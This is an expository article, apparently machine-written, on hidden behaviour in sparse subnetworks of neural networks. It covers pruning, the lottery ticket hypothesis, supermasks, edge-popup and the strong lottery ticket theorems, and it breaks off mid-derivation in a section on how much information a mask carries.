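# Latent functionality hidden in sparse subnetworks of trained models

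## Networks, masks and subnetworks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has billions. Training sets the weights using an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which runs examples through the network in small random batches and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed and determine what the network computes. Deleting some weights and leaving the rest unchanged produces another network, which may behave much like the original, perform worse, or behave differently. Latent functionality is behaviour that appears in such a cut-down network but never in the whole one.

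In standard notation, a network is f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of weights. A mask m is a list with a zero or a one for each weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written θ⊙m, keeps the weights whose mask entry is one and sets the others to zero. The network with these masked weights, f(x; θ⊙m), is a subnetwork. Its sparsity is the share of weights set to zero.

A neuron with three weights is enough to show what a mask can do. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the weights be 2, 1 and −3, so that f(x; θ) = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃). Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let x₃ always be 1.

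| x₁ | x₂ | Whole neuron, m = (1,1,1) | m = (1,1,0) | m = (1,0,0) | m = (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The whole neuron outputs zero on all four inputs. Under the mask (1,1,0), it outputs the value of the two-digit binary number formed by x₁ and x₂, with the two remaining weights unchanged. If x₃ could also be 0, the whole neuron would do the same thing unmasked, so a claim that a network "never" does something is meaningful only for a stated set of inputs. Three weights allow 2³ = 8 masks, whereas a network with 266,000 weights allows 2 to the power 266,000, a number about 80,000 digits long. With that many masks available, some of what a subnetwork does may be due more to the choice of mask than to the weights.

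### Pruning

Most research on masks has had the more practical aim of pruning, which means removing weights from a network, usually to make it smaller or faster, while changing its behaviour as little as possible. It is difficult to choose which weights to remove. Pruning methods give each weight an importance score and delete the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's absolute value, on the assumption that a small weight contributes little to any sum.

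That reasoning fails when the inputs differ greatly in scale. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and 2, and the inputs they multiply are typically around 100 and 1. The small weight then contributes about 50 to the sum and the large one about 2, so deleting by size removes the wrong one. Language models do have this problem: above roughly six billion parameters, a few of their internal values run about a hundred times larger than the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore scored each weight by its size times its typical input:

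S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text (128 passages in the experiments). The method, called Wanda, ranks each weight only against others that feed the same output neuron, and deletes the same share of each neuron's incoming weights.

Sun and colleagues tested Wanda on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, by deleting half the weights in nearly every layer and measuring average accuracy on seven tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 per cent when whole, 46.9 after removing the smallest weights and 54.2 after pruning with Wanda. The largest model, with 65 billion parameters, scored 67.0 when whole, 62.7 after removing the smallest weights and 66.7 with Wanda. Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged. SparseGPT, the main competing method at the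 time, adjusts them to compensate for the deletions, so its output is not strictly a subnetwork of the original. The Wanda result for the 65-billion-parameter model therefore shows that a large trained language model contains a subnetwork half its size that does about as well on these tasks without any adjustment to its weights. Because the scores are averages over seven tasks, the subnetwork and the full model could still differ considerably on individual tasks or on tasks that were not tested.

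### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning after training can often remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, at least if the network is then trained further. But in practice, such small networks had trained badly from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the starting weights were the reason. They hypothesised that any dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained alone from its own starting weights, reaches at least the full network's test accuracy in no more steps than the full network needs.

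In symbols, let θ₀ be the random starting weights. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest error on held-out data at step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork f(x; θ₀⊙m), trained with m fixed, does so at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and the number of ones in m is far smaller than the number of weights. Such a subnetwork is a winning ticket. To look for one, Frankle and Carbin used the following procedure:

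1. Draw random starting weights θ₀.
2. Train the whole network.
3. Delete a fixed percentage of the trained weights, smallest first. The positions of the survivors give the mask m.
4. Reset each surviving weight to the value it had in θ₀.
5. Train the resulting subnetwork and compare it with the original.

Steps 2 to 4 can run once or repeatedly. Deleting about 20 per cent of the remaining weights in each round leaves 51 per cent of the original weights after three rounds and 3.5 per cent after fifteen. This repeated process, called iterative magnitude pruning, found smaller tickets than a single large cut. The table gives the main results for four small image classifiers. LeNet classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the three Conv networks classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. Percentages in brackets are the share of weights kept.

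| Network | Weights | Fastest learning, against the full network | Largest gain in accuracy | Smallest share kept without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 1.6 times (21%) | 0.3 points (13.5%) | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times (8.8%) | 3.4 points (4.6%) | about 2% |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times (9.2%) | 3.5 points (11.1%) | about 2% |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times (15.1%) | 3.3 points (26.4%) | about 2% |

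In the control experiment, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but gave the remaining connections new random weights. The more heavily these networks were pruned, the more slowly they learned. With 21 per cent of LeNet's weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest held-out error 2.5 times sooner than the version with new weights. So the pattern of connections alone does not explain the result. The initial values matter less at mild sparsity. VGG-19, a deeper network, can lose up to 80 per cent of its 20 million weights, start again from new random values and still match the original network.

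From the beginning, tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. Frankle and Carbin found them in VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network only after lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) or raising it gradually from zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) then ran the procedure with standard settings on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 using CIFAR-10, and on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 using ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Resetting to θ₀ failed in all four networks. The subnetworks were 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks and did no better than subnetworks chosen at random.

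Resetting the surviving weights to their values from a little way into training worked. For ResNet-20 the right point was about step 500, under 1 per cent of the way through; for VGG-16 it was step 1,000, and for ResNet-50 the fifth pass through the data, about 5 per cent of the way. To find out why, the researchers trained two copies of a subnetwork from the same point with the examples in different orders, then measured the error at points on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy when the error stayed flat along the line, but fell short when the error rose to a peak. In other words, the order of the examples early in training can still lead a large network to quite different solutions, and a mask taken from one solution is of little use in training towards another. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (Maene,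 Li and Moens, 2021) supported this explanation by showing that, when very large batches were used to steady training, resetting ResNet-20 all the way to its starting weights worked.

### The ticket still has to be trained

Frankle and Carbin's experiments establish only that a certain subnetwork, the winning ticket, trains well. Before training, the ticket does not yet match the trained network, and the lottery ticket hypothesis is no evidence that the network already contains a finished function. Frankle and Carbin checked whether the ticket's starting weights were already near their final values and found that they moved further during training than the other weights did. Training is still commonly described as "finding" a subnetwork that already existed and already worked. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a careful version of this description, in which practical training "resembles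 identification of a pre-existing subnetwork". Every subnetwork does exist before training in the sense that its mask does. The idea comes partly from Frankle and Carbin's own conjecture, which they labelled untested, that SGD picks out a well-initialised subnetwork and trains it.

Later work found that the advantage comes mostly from the earlier training run, whose solution the tickets in effect relearn. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared retrained tickets with the pruned network that had supplied their mask, using networks with the same mask and fresh random weights as controls. On ResNet-50, the retrained tickets ended up five times closer to the pruned network than the controls did, and error did not rise along the straight line between the weights of the ticket and the pruned network. The tickets disagreed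 with the pruned network's predictions on 9 per cent of images, against 20 per cent for the controls.

Closeness alone might be a side effect of stable training, so Maene and colleagues tested the link by adding a penalty that pushed each round of retraining away from the solutions of earlier rounds. The tickets lost their advantage, while networks restarted from fresh random weights did as well as before. The researchers concluded that iterative pruning could not have found the known tickets without first training the dense network. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) offered a geometric explanation for this dependence. In their account, the mask selects a set of directions in weight space that still passes through the low-error region around the trained solution, and retraining leads back to that region. Most of what is special about a winning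 ticket's mask therefore comes from a training run that has already taken place.

The starting weights do contribute something. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) built networks that evaluate logical formulas with as few as 16 hidden neurons, small enough that every internal pattern can be read. In one representative run, the trained network was 97.8 per cent accurate, and keeping only the largest quarter of its trained weights reduced that to 72.5 per cent. Applying the same mask to the untrained starting weights gave 85.6 per cent, and retraining from there raised it to 96.3. Patterns close to the final ones were already present at the start, and the mask brought out more of them, but Bebchuk and Shavit call these precursors and "not a finished circuit". Retraining moved some of them to different neurons.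 Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that a mask alone can lift an untrained network well above chance, and they named such masks supermasks. Their claim is separate from the lottery ticket hypothesis and stronger than it.

The lottery ticket hypothesis has held up as an observation about networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, judged that the phenomenon exists broadly, and Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that it generally extends to Bayesian networks, which attach a measure of uncertainty to their predictions. The hypothesis has been disappointing as a way to save computation, because finding a ticket usually requires the compute-intensive training it was supposed to replace. Jeffares and van der Schaar quote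 Frankle's own view, from 2023, that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area.

Faster searches have appeared since. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) describes one that took 7.9 minutes to find a ResNet-20 subnetwork with 99.3 per cent of the weights removed, compared with 95 minutes for the older procedure. The faster method's subnetwork was also more accurate, at 74.0 per cent against 68.3. A full ResNet-20 reaches about 92 per cent, so neither subnetwork is a winning ticket in the original sense.

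The meaning of "ticket" has also shifted. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) fine-tuned small pretrained language models with reinforcement learning on mathematics and sorting tasks. Updating a random 1 per cent of the weights did as well as updating all of them, and nearly all of the 20 random selections they tried succeeded, with almost no overlap between them. Their masks determine which weights may change. The other 99 per cent keep their pretrained values and still contribute to every output, so these "tickets" are not subnetworks in the sense of f(x; θ⊙m), and their success does not show that any small part of the model works alone.

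### Subnetworks, circuits and features

The term "feature" is easy to confuse with "subnetwork". It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which are the values the network computes while it processes an input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and in simple cases just one neuron. The paper's standard example is a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. The term is now used more loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features. In all of these uses, a feature is part of the network's activity on some input,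 whereas a mask is a choice among weights and involves no input.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one are positive along the shape of the curve, so a reader can see from the weights how the network recognises the curve. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) gives three criteria now in use for a circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model, include every part the model uses for that task, and include nothing irrelevant.

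The first of these criteria, that a circuit explains something the whole network does, separates circuits from subnetworks. Any mask defines a subnetwork, even if what the subnetwork does is unrelated to what the whole network does. For example, the neuron with its third weight removed is a subnetwork that counts in binary, but it is not a circuit for anything the full neuron does on those four inputs.

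*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes circuit probing, which trains a mask over a model's weights to find the sparsest subnetwork that can compute a quantity researchers suspect the model uses. Showing that the model does use the quantity requires separate evidence, because a search over masks can find a subnetwork that computes it even if the whole model never does.

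*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Latent functions fit this approach poorly because the whole network shows no corresponding behaviour to start from. This raises the questions of whether one set of weights can hold behaviour that the whole network never shows and, if so, whether anyone examining the network could tell.

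## Working subnetworks inside untrained networks

Untrained networks provide the clearest cases of weights holding behaviour that the whole network never shows. A digit classifier with random weights scores about 10 per cent on the ten classes of MNIST, which is chance level. The right mask, called a supermask, can turn the same weights into a good classifier. Researchers found the first supermasks while trying to explain why lottery tickets work.

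### Masks learned in place of weights

Zhou and colleagues suspected that most of the weights that the lottery ticket procedure deletes had been shrinking during training, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction. To test this, they froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero, and the tickets did worse except at high sparsity. Then they zeroed only the deleted weights that had shrunk and left the others at their starting values. These networks matched the original tickets at low sparsity and beat them at high sparsity. Zhou and colleagues concluded that masking is itself a form of training. If so, a mask alone should improve an otherwise untrained network.

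In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on MNIST, built a mask that kept its largest final weights, and applied the mask to the untrained starting weights. Accuracy rose from 10 per cent, the level of chance, to nearly 40 per cent. A stricter mask, which favoured large weights that had also kept their sign throughout training, reached 80 per cent on MNIST and 24 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is also 10 per cent. When the starting weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in their random signs, the same kind of mask reached 86 per cent on MNIST and 41 per cent on CIFAR-10.

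All of these masks use information from a completed training run. Zhou and colleagues next searched for masks directly. They gave every weight an adjustable probability of being kept. At each step, they drew a random mask from these probabilities, ran examples through the resulting subnetwork, and used SGD to adjust the probabilities to reduce the error. SGD did not change the weights themselves. The table gives test accuracy for networks whose weights all have the same magnitude. In the third column, the search also scaled up each layer's remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

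| Network | Mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 86.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 65.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

With rescaling, choosing which random weights to keep gave accuracy within about three percentage points of ordinary training on every network, and slightly higher than ordinary training on MNIST. However, the networks were small, the datasets were easy, and the random draws made the search noisy.

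### Edge-popup

With millions of weights, a search that draws a new mask at every step will almost never see the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the random draws with a fixed rule. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

1. Give every connection a random weight w, which never changes, and a positive score s, which does.
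2. In each layer, keep the k per cent of weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Run a batch of examples through this subnetwork and measure the error L.
4. Update the score of every connection, including the deleted ones.
5. Repeat from step 2. The last selection is the mask.

For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the update in step 4 is

s_uv ← s_uv − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w_uv

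Here Z_u is the output of neuron u, I_v is the total input to neuron v, and α is the learning rate. The derivative ∂L/∂I_v is the rate at which the error rises as v's input increases. If it is −2, more input to v would reduce the error. With α = 0.1, a connection that would supply 0.3 of input then has its score raised by 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A deleted connection that would keep reducing the error gains score with each batch until it re-enters the subnetwork, hence the name.

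A tiny change in one score usually leaves the selection in step 2 unchanged, so the true derivative of the error with respect to a score is zero almost everywhere. Edge-popup therefore uses an approximate update, which leaves the selection rule out and treats the score as if it multiplied the weight directly. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one connection replaces another under this update, the error on the current batch falls, provided the error function is smooth enough and the swap is a small change.

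On CIFAR-10, the best subnetworks kept between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights. Keeping nearly all of them gave poor results because the subnetwork was then almost the whole random network. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is greatest when half the weights are kept, so there are more subnetworks to search through. Widening the network also helped, even when the number of kept weights stayed the same. A sufficiently wide random Conv-6 with half its weights deleted did as well as the same network after full training.

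ImageNet was a harder test. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the number of weights in use. The masked networks kept 30 per cent of their weights.

| Network | Trained | Masked, random signs and one size per layer | Masked, weights from a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% (21.8 million) | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% (25 million) | 68.6% (7.6 million) | 61.7% (7.6 million) |
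| ResNet-101 | – | 72.3% (13 million) | 66.2% (13 million) |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.1% (69 million) | 73.3% (20.6 million) | 68.0% (20.6 million) |

The best-known result is the match between the masked Wide ResNet-50 and the trained ResNet-34, which both reached 73.3 per cent accuracy. The match required a random network about three times the size of the trained one, with weights that all had the same magnitude. With normally distributed weights, the more usual way to start a network, the masked version scored more than five points lower. Even the same-magnitude version scored about five points below a trained Wide ResNet-50.

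Similar results are possible without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave every connection several fixed random values and used a similar scoring method to pick one. Eight values per connection were enough for 98.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST and, in the larger VGG-19, 91 per cent on CIFAR-10. A mask is the special case in which each connection has two options, one random and one zero. In both cases, the network's skill comes from many choices among values unrelated to the task.

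### Many functions from one set of weights

If a network's function depends largely on which weights are kept, different masks should produce different functions from the same weights. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) tested this within a single model in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of similar layers. Shen and colleagues built a translation model with six layers to process the source sentence and six to generate the translation. They used the same random weights in every layer but applied a different mask to each, which they found with the edge-popup method. The results below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

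| Model | German to English (IWSLT14) | English to German (WMT14) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| One random layer, masked | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| The same, with pretrained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same, with pretrained embeddings and double width | 34.14 | 25.24 |

The second row is the purest result because even the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, were random. Its score was 85 per cent of the trained score on the smaller dataset and 63 per cent on the larger one. Shen and colleagues' headline figures of 98 and 92 per cent come from the last row, where the embeddings came from trained models and the layers were twice as wide. A stack of separate random layers did no better than one random layer reused, so the masks alone supplied all the differences between layers that the model needed.

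*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from layers to whole tasks. Training a network on a new task usually worsens its performance on earlier ones because it overwrites the old weights. Wortsman and colleagues instead kept the weights of one random network fixed and learned a separate mask for each task, so learning a new task could not affect performance on earlier ones.

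One experiment split ImageNet into 100 smaller classification tasks. Separate networks trained for each task averaged 92.6 per cent accuracy and took 10.2 billion bytes to store. One random network with 100 masks reached 89.6 per cent in 195 million bytes. A version with sparser masks reached 86.4 per cent in 65.5 million bytes, less than the 102 million needed for a single trained network. The masks take little storage because each needs at most one bit per weight, and the random weights need not be stored because, as Zhou and colleagues had noted, a computer can regenerate them from their seed.

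In another experiment, a single network learned 2,500 tasks. Each was MNIST with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. At test time the program had to work out from the image alone which of the 2,500 masks to use. Trying them all would be slow, so Wortsman and colleagues applied a blend of every mask at once:

p(α) = f(x; θ ⊙ (α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_k m_k))

Every α starts at 1/k, where k is the number of masks. The output p gives a probability for each class, and its entropy H is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The right mask should make H low, so the program computed how fast H would fall as each α increased and chose the mask with the steepest fall. One calculation on a single image was often enough. When no mask stood out, the program could treat the task as new and start another mask. This let it learn thousands of tasks without labels marking where one ended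 and the next began.

The 2,500 tasks are all versions of one easy problem, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number. The ImageNet tasks differ more from one another, and the results on them are also strong. Each mask still had to be learned from labelled data for its task, and Wortsman and colleagues note that this takes about as much computation as training the weights.

### The strong lottery ticket theorems

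Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network always contains a subnetwork as accurate as a trained network with the same number of weights. This is called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, and such a subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket. Their supporting argument was rough. If q is the tiny probability that any one subnetwork has suitable weights, and S is the number of subnetworks, then the probability that none is suitable is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The argument treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, and it doesn't show how large the network must be.

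Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof with a definite size. Their theorem concerns a target network F, which is the network to imitate, and a larger random network g. The target has l layers of at most d neurons, and each neuron outputs its sum if positive and zero otherwise. No layer's weights may increase the length of the list of numbers they act on, and there is a cap on the size of each individual weight. The random network has 2l layers, with every weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Choose any tolerance ε and any acceptable probability of failure δ. If g is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a mask m such that

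|F(x) − g(x; θ⊙m)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1.

So the subnetwork gives almost the same output as the target on every input in the range, including the target's mistakes, which is a stronger result than matching its accuracy. The limit on input length is necessary because doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, and with it any error. The subnetwork also uses as many weights as the target, up to a constant factor.

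The extra depth has a simple purpose. A mask can keep a random weight or delete it, but cannot set it to a chosen value. The proof therefore replaces each target connection with routes through an added layer of neurons, so that the product of two random weights stands in for one target weight. Each added neuron passes on only positive values, which is why the construction needs one route for positive inputs and another for negative ones:

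wx = max(0, wx) − max(0, −wx)

For each target weight, Malach and colleagues looked for a single pair of such routes whose random weights were close to the required values. Close matches are rare, so the network had to be enormous. Later the same year, two proofs sharply reduced the required width by combining many random weights to imitate each target weight. Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, built each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters and eighths. To make small pieces common enough, they drew the random weights from a distribution concentrated near zero. They also removed several earlier limits on the target's weights and inputs. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, showed that an even narrower network is enough, with weights drawn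 from an ordinary uniform distribution.

The last column of the table evaluates each formula for a target with d = 100, l = 3, and ε = δ = 0.01. The values leave out constants and minor factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Proof | Required width of the random network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | d⁵l²/ε² | 900 trillion |
| Orseau and colleagues | d² log(dl/ε) | 100,000 |
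| Pensia and colleagues | d log(dl/min(ε, δ)) | 1,000 |

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues is also stronger in that, with high probability, a single random network has a suitable mask for every target of the given shape. One could therefore draw the network before choosing the target.

### Building a weight from random numbers

The fall in width comes from a problem called subset sum: given a list of numbers, find some that add up to a target. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random network offers six candidates:

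0.81, −0.52, 0.23, −0.14, 0.66, −0.91

The closest single candidate is 0.23, which misses by 0.14. Keeping the first four gives 0.81 − 0.52 + 0.23 − 0.14 = 0.38, which misses by 0.01. Keeping the second, third and fifth gives −0.52 + 0.23 + 0.66 = 0.37, an exact match. The masks for these two choices are (1,1,1,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0,1,0). Six numbers have 2⁶ = 64 subsets. Their sums range from −1.57 to 1.70 and are about 0.05 apart on average, so a close match is not surprising.

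Each further candidate doubles the number of subsets. The range of the sums grows much more slowly, so the typical gap between neighbouring sums shrinks by nearly half each time. Ten more candidates multiply the number of subsets by 1,024 and make the gaps several hundred times smaller. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ sums, and reaching a precision of ε takes roughly 1/ε of them. Setting 2ⁿ equal to 1/ε gives

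n ≈ log₂(1/ε)

times a constant that allows for uneven gaps. For a precision of 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 7, and for one part in a million it is about 20. Picking the single closest candidate would take around a hundred random numbers in the first case and a million in the second.

Counting subsets does not rule out large gaps between their sums. George Lueker proved in 1998 that, with high probability, a number of uniform random draws proportional to log(1/ε) is enough for every target between −0.5 and 0.5 to have a subset that sums to within ε of it. Pensia and colleagues adapted this result to pairs of weights on either side of an added neuron, then extended it from a single weight to a neuron, a layer and a whole network. Within a layer, every output neuron can use the same added neurons, because each has its own random connections to them and its own part of the mask. This sharing accounts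 for the factor of d between the network width in their result and the width in Orseau and colleagues' result.

No construction could use far fewer weights, at least for networks of fixed depth. A network with N weights has at most 2^N subnetworks. To imitate every possible layer of d² weights to precision ε, it needs roughly (1/ε)^(d²) different subnetworks, one for each distinguishable target. So N must be at least about d² log₂(1/ε), which matches the size of the construction apart from smaller terms. The bound holds for any distribution of random weights.

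Pensia and colleagues also tried the construction. They trained a two-layer network with 397,000 weights to 97.19 per cent accuracy on MNIST and replaced each weight with the best subset of about 21 random numbers. The copy had the same accuracy. Finding the subsets took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

Malach and colleagues also showed that finding the best mask for a given dataset is computationally hard in the worst case, because an efficient method would also solve a training problem known to be hard under standard assumptions. Edge-popup therefore isn't guaranteed to find the best subnetwork. They further showed that in a network with one hidden layer, masks that remove only whole neurons are no more powerful than fixing random hidden neurons and training only the output layer. That approach cannot efficiently imitate even a single neuron of the usual kind, so the power of supermasks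 depends on being able to delete individual weights.

### Attention and quantised weights

The 2020 theorems covered only fully connected networks, and later work extended them to convolutional ones. Transformers posed a new problem because they use attention, which lets each position in a text draw information from other positions. Attention uses two weight matrices to turn each position's activations into a "query" and a "key", then compares queries with keys by multiplying them. Pruning one random matrix cannot in general reproduce an arbitrary target matrix, so imitating the query and key matrices separately fails.

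Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that attention's comparison between tokens depends only on the product of the query and key matrices. The subset-sum method needs two consecutive random matrices to imitate one target matrix, and these two can fill that role. The same applies to the value and output matrices, which produce the attention mechanism's output. Attention therefore needs no added layers, and the random version must be wider than the target only by a logarithmic factor. The error bound does not grow with the length of the text.

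Otsuka and colleagues extended the proof to whole transformers, but without the normalisation layers that working language models use to keep their activations in a steady range. In a small synthetic task, the error fell exponentially as the random network got wider, as the theorem predicts. They also applied edge-popup to versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with random weights, using text from Wikipedia. The theory calls for larger weights than usual in the query and key matrices, and making them about 2.8 times larger produced subnetworks whose prediction error was closer to that of trained models.

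All these theorems treat weights as numbers of unlimited precision, whereas computers store them in a fixed number of bits. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, proved a version for quantised weights, which can take only evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. Let h be the spacing and Δ the error allowed for each weight, counted in steps of size h. The random network then needs to be wider than the target by a factor proportional to

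log((1/h + 1)/(Δ + 1))

If the spacing shrinks towards zero while the allowed error Δh stays fixed at ε, this becomes log(1/ε), the earlier result. If Δ is zero, it becomes log(1/h + 1), and the mask reproduces every target weight exactly. The probability of failure falls exponentially as the random network widens. An earlier proof for exact copies, by Kumar and Natale (2025), showed only a much slower decrease.

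Exact copying is also fast. Kumar and colleagues solved a subset-sum problem for each of the 25 million weights of a ResNet-50, with the weight, stored in 8 bits, as the target. This took about 33 minutes on a CPU without parallel computation, or roughly 80 microseconds per weight. Pensia and colleagues had needed about seven seconds of processor time per weight, although they used a general-purpose solver to find the best subset of high-precision numbers. The 33 minutes cover only the subset-sum problems, and Kumar and colleagues did not run the resulting subnetwork on images in this experiment.

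### What the theorems assume

This calculation is fast only because each subset sum is given a target weight, which means someone must already have trained the network that the mask will copy. Kumar and colleagues call this target network "merely a proof artifact" and note that it is unknown in practice. Without a target, the mask can be found by a search like edge-popup, which needs labelled examples and its own training run. In both cases, the information about the task enters through the choice of mask, and whether the random network "contains" the function is a separate question.

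The random network must also be larger than its target. The general proofs use a random network that is twice as deep as the target, except in attention, and wider by the logarithmic factor. In the MNIST copy by Pensia and colleagues, each target weight had about 21 random candidates, or more than eight million for the whole network. Their counting argument shows that no random network can imitate every target of its own size to high precision. The required size depends on the function being copied, so a network much smaller than a given model could still hold many simpler functions.

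The proofs assume that weights are drawn independently at random. Training makes weights depend on one another and on the data, so the theorems do not directly apply to a trained network.

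## What it takes for weights to contain a function

When a mask gives a network a new ability, it is natural to conclude that the ability was in the weights all along. For a function F, the reasoning is:

1. Some mask makes the network compute F.
2. The weights that remain have exactly the values they had before.
3. So the weights contain F.

Random networks meet both premises for almost any F. The strong lottery ticket theorems imply that a single random network, if wide enough, almost certainly has masks for a digit classifier, for the same classifier with its ten labels scrambled, and for classifiers of data that nobody has collected yet. If the inference were valid, the network would contain all of these functions, and saying that it contained any one of them would be uninformative. The premises omit where the specification of F came from, and when the weights are random, it can only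 have come from the mask.

### The information in a mask

A mask can specify a great deal. If it keeps a share k of N weights, there are about 2 to the power N·H(k) masks of that kind, where

H(k) = −k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)

is the binary entropy of k. Picking out one of them therefore takes about N·H(k) bits. With 30 per cent of the weights kept, H(k) is 0.88, so a mask over 10 million weights takes 8.8 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes. The LeNet digit classifier has 266,000 weights, which at 32 bits each come to 8.5 million bits. A file the size of the mask could therefore hold the whole trained classifier, with no need for the random network.

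Masks that delete only a few weights are much shorter:

| Weights deleted, out of 10 million | Bits needed to specify the mask |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 million |
| 70% | 8.8 million |
| 10% | 4.7 million |
| 1% | 810,000 |
| 100 weights | 1,800 |
| 1 weight | 23 |

These figures are upper limits on what the mask contributes, because many masks may make the network compute the same function. Suppose one mask in a thousand makes it compute F. If two people share a numbered list of random masks, one can tell the other which mask works by sending its position in the list, which takes about 10 bits. If a share p of all masks works, about log₂(1/p) bits are enough. So the size of the mask file matters less than the length of the shortest instructions for producing a working mask.

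### What the weights save

Let K(F) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes F. Let K(F|θ) be the length of the shortest program that computes F when it can read the weights θ for free. The difference,

K(F) − K(F|θ),

is the number of bits that the weights save. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used the same difference, with a text in place of F, to define how much information a model holds about that text. No procedure can compute K exactly, because none can find the shortest program in every case. But any working description of F gives an upper limit, and rough limits are often enough. If F is a task and not an exact function, K(F) can stand for the shortest program that performs the task to a stated accuracy.

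For a random network, the saving is close to zero. A generator program and a seed of perhaps 64 bits are usually enough to reproduce its weights. Adding the seed and the generator turns any description of F that uses the weights into one that does not. Apart from a small constant, then,

K(F) − K(F|θ) ≤ K(θ),

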